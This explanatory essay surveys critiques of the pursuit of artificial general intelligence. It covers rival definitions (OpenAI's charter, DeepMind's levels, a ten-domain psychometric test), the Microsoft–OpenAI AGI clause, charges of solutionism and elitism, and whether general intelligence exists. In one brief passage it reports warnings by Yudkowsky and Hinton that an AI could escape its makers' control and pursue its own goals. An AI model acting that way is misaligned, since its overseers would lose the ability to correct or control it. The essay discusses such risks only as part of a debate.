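# Critiques of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as ill-defined, utopian or elitist

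## What is artificial general intelligence, and what do its critics object to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Researchers and companies disagree about what the terms mean beyond these rough definitions.

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a single program that could handle complex problems in many domains and direct its own activity, without having to know everything at the start. They call software built for one task "narrow AI", and give chess-playing, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem-proving as examples. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to read a contract. Wang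 (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that its author still updates, complains that opponents attack the idea of a machine that solves every problem, which no AGI researcher has proposed. The researchers claim that an AGI could come to solve any problem "given proper experience".

### How the goal arose

The aim is as old as the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, studying what they called artificial intelligence. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines that used language, formed concepts, solved problems then reserved for humans and improved themselves,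 and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

The General Problem Solver, a famous early program, split a goal into smaller goals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that it could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing. According to Wang, most researchers in the 1970s and 1980s turned to special-purpose solutions for particular problems. Wang and Goertzel, in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), report that some colleagues welcomed the rigour this brought, while others thought the field had lost a great deal in exchange. Pennachin and Goertzel write that by the early 2000s, work on general machines had the same reputation as work on perpetual motion.

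The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) applied it to systems that could replace human brains in any task from running a factory to planning a battle. Gubrud feared that such systems would set off an arms race. Few people noticed the phrase, and it later spread by another route. Some five years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2006 according to Wang. About forty researchers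 attended the first workshop on the subject in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008.

Companies then took up the goal. Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis recalls the field as "very unfashionable" at the time. According to an article reprinted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he hesitated mid-sentence before saying "AGI" on a San Francisco stage in August 2010. Five years later, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders expected AI, "in the extreme case", to match people on virtually every intellectual task, and they wanted an institution in place that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

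OpenAI, Anthropic and Google-owned DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Some of the field's leading figures already look beyond AGI to superintelligence. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI and its partners announced a data-centre programme at the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". By the end of November he and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

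As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "Proto-AGI" because the evidence at its launch did not show human-level ability across the full range of real life.

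### Three charges

Critics of this pursuit make three main charges: that the goal is ill-defined, that it is solutionist and that it is elitist.

One objection is that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research. Critics argue that a goal can guide research only if people can tell whether a result brings them closer to it, but those who say they are pursuing AGI mean different things by the term and share no test for having reached it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix that talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus" in which everyone assumes that everyone else knows what it is and agrees that it is good. Her co-author Eryk Salvaggio, who teaches humanities computing and design, added that the vagueness is useful to developers because they can present almost any result as progress toward AGI.

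Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, concedes much of this. He writes that no real system will ever be totally general and that "intelligence" is "a rather poorly defined term". The critics' premise about steering research is weaker. Wang lists several incompatible readings of "general" that researchers have worked under for years, and thinks each has theoretical and practical value. Another of Mitchell's co-authors, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, told Hendrix that he had come to the literature as an outsider and was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful". Researchers can do careful work without agreeing on what AGI means, but it is harder to see how they could declare that they had achieved it.

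"Solutionism" is the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for recasting social and political matters as problems with a technical fix. Critics apply it to the promise that AGI will be intelligent enough to solve humanity's great problems, such as climate change. They argue that many of those problems persist because people want different things, or because somebody profits from the way things are, and that more intelligence would not remove such conflicts. The machine therefore could not solve these problems, and waiting for it takes time and attention from the politics that might. Salvaggio told Hendrix that democracy consists of contesting what to do, so "if you solve democracy, you ultimately end democracy". The science writer Adam Becker, whose work Lawfare reviews, says AI's older visionaries also believe that technology can cure all ills.

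How widely this criticism applies depends on which problems "many" includes. It has little force against promises to solve technical problems such as predicting the shape of a protein, where a more intelligent machine helps and where DeepMind won an international contest in 2018. It is strong against promises to settle questions such as who should pay to cut carbon emissions.

Elitism covers several complaints. The central one is that a few companies and their investors are deciding to build AGI without the consent of the people it would affect. AGI would transform everyone's life, as its builders themselves insist, and people ought to have a say in decisions that will transform their lives. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people". James O'Sullivan, a lecturer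 in digital humanities, argues that talk of inevitability hides the fact that building AGI is a choice. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he says that once people accept that AGI is coming regardless, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

Critics also make two complaints of elitism. One is that a few people will collect most of the gains from AGI. The other is that its builders rank people by intelligence, a habit that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace to a group of movements they call TESCREAL.

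### Why the charges stand or fall separately

Critics often combine the charges, and there are real links between them. Mitchell, for example, argues that an undefined goal lets people in power present whatever they already wanted to build as progress. But such a link is a claim about how things happen to work, and does not make one charge evidence for another.

*The Myth of AGI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI, in an agreement that later leaked, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is specific enough to test, so it largely answers the complaint that AGI has no clear meaning. It does not answer the complaint about consent, because the public had no part in choosing that goal. Conversely, a parliament could debate AGI for a year and vote by a large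 majority to fund it without a clear idea of what it was funding.

The objection to solutionism can also apply without the other two. Suppose a country voted in a referendum to hand its climate policy to a machine with a well-specified goal. The voters would have consented and the goal would be clear, but the country would still be wrongly treating a dispute over who pays as a calculation. A company that wanted AGI only to sell office software would not be promising a utopia, yet it might still be deciding for everyone. The complaints about elitism are also separate from one another, since a lab could share all its profits and still never have asked permission.

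Evidence therefore affects some of these criticisms more than others. Better machines may make AGI easier to define, because people can argue about systems they have used. They may also solve some problems that critics had considered political. But building better machines does not settle who agreed to build them, and that question matters more as the machines become more capable.

### Who the critics are

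The critics who make these charges do not share a single position. Some think the technology is oversold. Bender and Hanna write that "AGI" is meant to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketing overexposed it. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven, quoted in Machine Learning Times, thinks AGI is "a lot like a conspiracy theory". In *Are you feeling it?*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor says that AGI, unlike computers and the internet, which were also sold as the future, "doesn't exist". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such a promise can last. Ordinary hype is tested within a few years, but the promise of a transformed civilisation has no date, so nobody can check it now and investors go on believing it.

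Other critics expect the technology to work and fear the result. Gubrud was an early example. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned of an AI that escapes its makers' control and pursues its own goals, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has come to fear something similar.

A third kind of critic objects mainly to who is in charge. These critics include O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. The categories overlap. Torres, for example, holds both that the machines are extremely dangerous and that their makers have no mandate.

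Each of these criticisms has precursors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that human understanding depends on bodily skill and a feel for situations, which explicit rules could not capture. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in the 1970s that people should not hand certain decisions to a computer even if it could make them.

Critics who call AGI oversold and those who call it dangerous would both like the companies to stop pursuing it, but they often quarrel, first because they disagree about what the systems can do. Warnings that the systems may escape control are fantasy if they cannot do what their makers promise, but calling them hype leaves the public unprepared if they can. The evidence of 2026 has gone against the sceptics, at least those who held that the systems do not really work. Their better arguments are now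 narrower: that the term "AGI" adds nothing to a description of what the systems do, and that the promises made for them still far exceed their abilities.

Critics of AGI and people who fear it also disagree about tactics, because each side suspects the other of helping the industry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. Warnings that a technology might end the world can attract investors by making it seem powerful. People who fear AGI can answer that the industry gains at least as much from being thought harmless, since lawmakers are unlikely to impose strict rules on a product they believe does not work.

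A single event can therefore confirm both views. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI in September 2026 as pleading for somebody to slow the race. People who already feared the technology could take that as a late admission of the danger. Nine days later, Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, gave the opposite reading. He argued that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that a story about dangerous machines might get them both. Critics who mainly object to the companies' power don't have to settle that dispute, because in either case they would not want the companies to make the decision.

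## Do the people building AGI agree on what it is?

The people building AGI do not agree on what it is, and some say so openly. OpenAI defines AGI by the paid work a machine could do. Researchers at Google DeepMind define it by how a machine ranks against skilled adults on mental tasks. A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, uses the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

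### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns only what a machine can do, regardless of whether it thinks, and economic value offers a possible way to measure that. Researchers at Google DeepMind counted both features as strengths when they reviewed earlier definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

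The definition in OpenAI's charter is hard to apply because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wages paid. A machine that outperformed every lawyer and programmer but no cleaner would score much higher by wages than by hours. The charter also leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best in their trade, and whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues guess that physical work does not count, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They add that law or custom might stop a machine from doing valuable work it is capable of, so it would never produce that value.

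OpenAI's later statements did not make the threshold clearer. In 2024 the company had a five-level scale of progress that ended with AI able to do the work of an organisation, but Fortune (2024) noted that the scale did not include the term AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned that wording in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

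### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and concluded that using a single threshold was a mistake. They proposed rating a system's performance on a scale of levels and separately labelling its breadth as "narrow" or "general".

| Level | Performance required | Narrow system they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
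| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI".

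They think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, but they match OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional AGI", a much stronger machine two levels higher on their scale.

The percentiles specify how well a system must perform, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set the share of them it must pass. They expect that a general system would have to pass a very high share of any future test, though probably not all of it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also criticized the scale for treating generality as all or nothing while dividing performance into five grades above "no AI". They proposed five degrees of generality instead.

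### Ten domains and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact of the definitions. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for them. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

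The paper adapts this into ten domains worth ten points each and counts a system with 100 points as an AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
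| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that neither could retain anything new from one day to the next. In a typical test item, the model has to recall a shopping list or a film the user showed it the previous week.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten scores equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by combining the same ten scores in ways that penalise a very weak domain more heavily. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero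 because one of the scores is zero.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now well out of date. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 scored 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Scores on this index cannot be converted into points on the ten-domain test, so they show that models have improved but not whether they improved in the domains where GPT-5 was weak.

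### One model, three verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes a good test case because Greg Brockman linked it to the arrival of AGI.

Whether Astra is AGI under the charter depends on what counts as work. Brockman stressed that Astra can operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. If only computer work counts, someone could argue that Astra qualifies, but they would have to list that work, decide how to weigh it and show that Astra outperforms people at more than half of it. If physical work such as nursing, cooking and building also counts, Astra probably fails because it has no body.

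The case for calling Astra an AGI is stronger on the DeepMind scale. "Competent AGI" requires only that a system match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and the best models of late 2026 exceed that level in programming, mathematics and much else. The scale also requires the ability to learn new skills. Astra's very high score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, is some evidence of that ability. Astra is probably a Competent AGI but not an Exceptional one.

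Even that verdict is open to challenge. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. If he is right, Astra would fail one standard set by Morris and colleagues, who write that a system falls short of a level if people can typically do tasks that it cannot. But they also write that a system that passes most of a suitable test has the level for practical purposes, so Astra could still qualify. Without an agreed test, both readings are defensible.

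The ten-domain definition is the hardest to satisfy. GPT-5 missed 43 points: ten for storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, retrieval and vision, and eight for hearing, reasoning and general knowledge combined. Astra would have to make up all 43 to count as an AGI, so if it had closed every gap except storage, it would have 90 points and still not qualify. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't raise the score because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

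Much then depends on what counts as memory. An AI agent can write notes to a file and search them the next day. This is acceptable under the charter, since an employer cares whether the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as a workaround that hides a missing ability. Two people could therefore watch Astra do the same job, agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

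Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split using older evidence. He checked whether several families of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. A performance-based definition did, but the psychometric definition, which uses the ten domains, did not. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

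A machine that did every kind of work better than any human, and remembered all of it, would meet all of the definitions. They conflict over machines that are brilliant at some things and poor at others, such as the models of 2026.

### The clause that put a price on AGI

Disagreement over a definition may do little harm until something depends on it. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

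When Microsoft invested that year, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 36-page contract came to light in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. The definition included no test for whether AGI had been achieved.

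A 2023 agreement introduced the $100 billion profit threshold. The figure came from the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which was roughly that amount, according to investor documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the threshold as an addition to the charter's wording. California Insider, reporting on the trial, cites a January 2023 Microsoft memo that gave a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, with the target growing by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. If the threshold for AGI followed what investors were owed, AGI would have become harder to achieve every year for reasons unrelated to the technology.

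While OpenAI was losing money, the companies could have argued about how much a system was able to earn, even with a figure attached. Profit was also a poor test of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions. A machine that could do everything a person can would also fail the test if its owner gave it away.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in open dispute, and each favoured the view of AGI that suited its side of their contract. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, which would have let them limit Microsoft's access to later technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

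OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, so a company with a stake in the answer no longer had the final decision. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). But the announcement did not include the panel members' names or the definition of AGI they would apply.

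At about the same time, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were promoting another milestone, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" when they got there, rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new partners including Amazon, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" (OpenAI (2026)). On 27 April, the two companies announced terms under which the definition no longer affected payments. OpenAI would share revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft would hold a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI (2026)). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

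Trouble with the definition may not have been the main reason, because the same deal let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company, which it had commercial reasons to want. Still, two companies with billions of dollars at stake and expert knowledge of the systems had spent years on a definition of AGI, and they eventually agreed on a date and a maximum payment instead.

### September 2026

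Brockman made his remarks about "the AGI era" a little over four months later, at a briefing where he presented Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing. Brockman conceded that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He now saw it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the terms of the previous October, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

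Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age. He had been milder in August 2025, when he told an interviewer that it was "not a super useful term".

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test that Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

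Brockman's and Altman's views can be reconciled, since someone can think that "AGI" is too loose a term to be useful and also that machines now do roughly what people once used it to describe. But if the term is as loose as both men say, a listener who hears that the AGI era has begun learns very little about Astra beyond what the test results had already shown. Siegler cynically concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, so OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

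### Do the definitions disagree because people value different things?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the field will not settle on a definition of AGI as it matures, or at least that more research alone will not produce agreement.

Their argument begins with the word "intelligence", which philosophers call a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. When we call a person's behaviour intelligent, we are partly reporting what the person did and partly approving of it. Anyone who defines or measures such a concept has to decide which behaviour deserves approval, and cannot decide that from facts alone. The same problem applies to AGI. A definition of AGI that serves as a goal is also a proposal about what kind of machine is worth building. People have different values, so they arrive at different definitions.

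The paper finds such decisions throughout the literature. OpenAI's charter favours work that earns money. DeepMind's levels leave out physical skill, while Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Most definitions compare a machine with one person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares it with the combined abilities of humanity. Many treat intelligence as skill at achieving any goal, so a machine devoted to making paperclips could be extremely intelligent. A different definition might require the machine to recognise that this goal is not worth pursuing.

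A defender can answer that some definitions are neutral. Morris and colleagues said that they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, like the levels of automation that engineers have agreed on for cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that one scale may not suit all of those purposes. Someone who worries most about human extinction will want a risk scale to measure different things than someone who worries about harm that AI is already doing. They also find one of the DeepMind researchers' objections to another test revealing. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, had proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues objected, among other things, that a machine aimed only at profit might be dangerous. That is a good reason not to build the machine, but it has no bearing on whether the machine would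 be intelligent.

The argument establishes that defining AGI involves choices the evidence does not settle, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of why people disagree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count even a preference for things that can be measured as a value. By that standard nearly every scientific definition is value-laden, including that of temperature, yet physicists do not argue about temperature the way people argue about AGI. The history of the AGI clause also points to a simpler cause. Microsoft and OpenAI stood to gain from different answers, so they could disagree even if they shared the same ideals.

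### Vague, ambiguous or contested

"Ill-defined" can mean several things, each calling for a different remedy. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does, and people can deal with that by choosing a cut-off. It is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bank" does, and a speaker can deal with that by saying which one they mean. It is contested if people use it for roughly the same thing but disagree about what matters in it, as they do with "democracy". If somebody defines democracy as regular elections, a person who thinks it also requires equality will reply that the definition leaves out the important part.

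The philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts of this last kind "essentially contested", because he thought the disputes about them could not end. The term "AGI" has all three defects. The "most" in OpenAI's charter is vague. "AGI" is ambiguous between a machine that can do people's jobs and a machine with the full range of a person's mental abilities. People also contest whether care and moral judgement should count for as much as paid work.

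Aguilera Briones finds that AGI fits several of Gallie's conditions. The term expresses approval, has many parts, is open to revision and is used by rivals who know they disagree. He leaves open whether AGI meets a further condition, that all sides recognise some shared example. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence, though some researchers doubt that even human intelligence is general. But the proposed definitions refer to different humans. Hendrycks uses a well-educated adult, while Morris uses a skilled practitioner of each task. AGI therefore fits Gallie's conditions only partially at best. Even a partial fit gives some reason to expect that better evidence about machines with uneven abilities will not end the argument over what to call them.

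One reply is that science manages well with concepts like these. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life and still argue over whether viruses are alive, but this has not held up the study of viruses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues name health as another thick concept, and nobody thinks medicine should wait for a definition of it. This refutes the claim that a field with a contested central term cannot do good science, but it does not settle whether a vague goal sends research in the wrong direction.

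The comparison with health is less reassuring when a decision depends on whether a system counts as AGI. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for high blood pressure measures the pressure and compares it with a medical body's published threshold, which other doctors can dispute, rather than asking whether the patient is "healthy". Doctors use the broad word in conversation but rely on narrower ones for decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI did something similar when they replaced AGI with a date. Announcing an "AGI era" does the opposite, because it uses the broad word to deliver a verdict.

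Another reply is that better measurement would solve the problem. The most developed version comes from Google DeepMind, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, who named AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties and propose giving a system tests it has never seen, giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and reporting what share of those people the system beats in each faculty. They admit that existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

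Tests like these would remove much of the vagueness, because somebody could check a claim such as "better than the median adult in all ten faculties". They may not settle what AGI is, though, since Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both draw on decades of psychology and arrive at different lists of ten. Memory accounts for three of the ten domains in the Hendrycks list and one of the ten faculties in the DeepMind list. Speed is worth a tenth of the Hendrycks score, while the DeepMind researchers would measure it separately. They would also test a system together with its built-in tools, so an agent with its own search tool could get credit for help that Hendrycks and colleagues consider a workaround.

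Further research might settle some of these differences, such as whether speed is a distinct mental ability, but not how much speed should count. The better case for measurement is that it makes such disagreements less pressing. People who disagree about whether GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI can agree that it was excellent at school mathematics and could not remember what happened the day before. An employer or a regulator would find those facts more useful than the percentage. Burnell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend a profile over a single score and do not say which profile would amount to AGI.

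For lawmakers and companies that still want to write "AGI" into a statute or contract, Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who can change it. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both had money at stake, negotiated the definition in their AGI clause between themselves. The expert panel would have given outsiders a say, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on the panel for only six months.

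## Is there such a thing as general intelligence or superintelligence?

Some critics think a better definition wouldn't help, because general intelligence doesn't exist. They argue that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities and that even human intelligence is specialised, so no machine could be "generally" intelligent.

### Many abilities, no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to picturing intelligence as a line that runs from a small animal through a human genius to a machine. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he compares this line to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below mammals and mammals below people. He writes that the ladder is a mistake because every living species has had three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He also doubts that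 anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Her reason, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, is that different abilities interfere with each other. Children explore widely, adults gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. The motives and mental capacities that suit one stage conflict with those that suit another.

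Psychologists do have evidence of a more unified intelligence, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor *g*. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet accepts this but points out that the tests contain only tasks people can perform, so they cannot show whether *g* would help with anything else. *g* also describes differences among people, so it does not provide a scale for comparing a person with a squirrel or a chess program.

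But people can often compare things without a single scale. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, it is clear who won without the points table. A claim of superintelligence is a comparison of this kind, since it covers nearly all intellectual tasks. Kelly responds to this claim by predicting that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His prediction may turn out to be right, but it makes sense only if "better at everything" means something.

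Kelly bases the forecast on an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so an all-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. Even if that is true, a superintelligence would only have to beat people, not the best specialised machines. A general program could lose every game to the best chess program and still defeat every human player. A similar reply applies to Gopnik's trade-offs, since a company can run many copies of a model at once and set some to explore while others do the work.

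*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the idea of general intelligence but denies that any single number could measure it without arbitrary choices. It counts a system as generally intelligent if it can reach many different goals in many different settings. On this account, AI can be general and still be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising errors in others.

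### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that even humans don't have general intelligence. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". People are bad at chess, for example, because in his view they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

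According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean a design that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can carry out any step-by-step calculation. He thinks brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

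In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue that people have neither general intelligence nor superintelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are worse, and it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. Moving about feels easy to people because their ancestors needed to do it to survive, but it is hard for computers. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that machines struggle with what people find easy and the reverse.

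Hassabis's test is too easy to pass. With unlimited memory and time, an ordinary laptop could run any learning program, so nearly every computer would be general in theory. LeCun's test is so strict that nothing finite could pass it. Neither test distinguishes a person from a chess program, which is what most people want the word "general" to do. A test that did so would measure how wide a range of real-world problems a system can learn to deal with, including problems that are new to it. People do well by that standard. Carlsen's defeats show that human ability has a low ceiling in chess, but people can also build a 747, which is far beyond anything evolution prepared them for.

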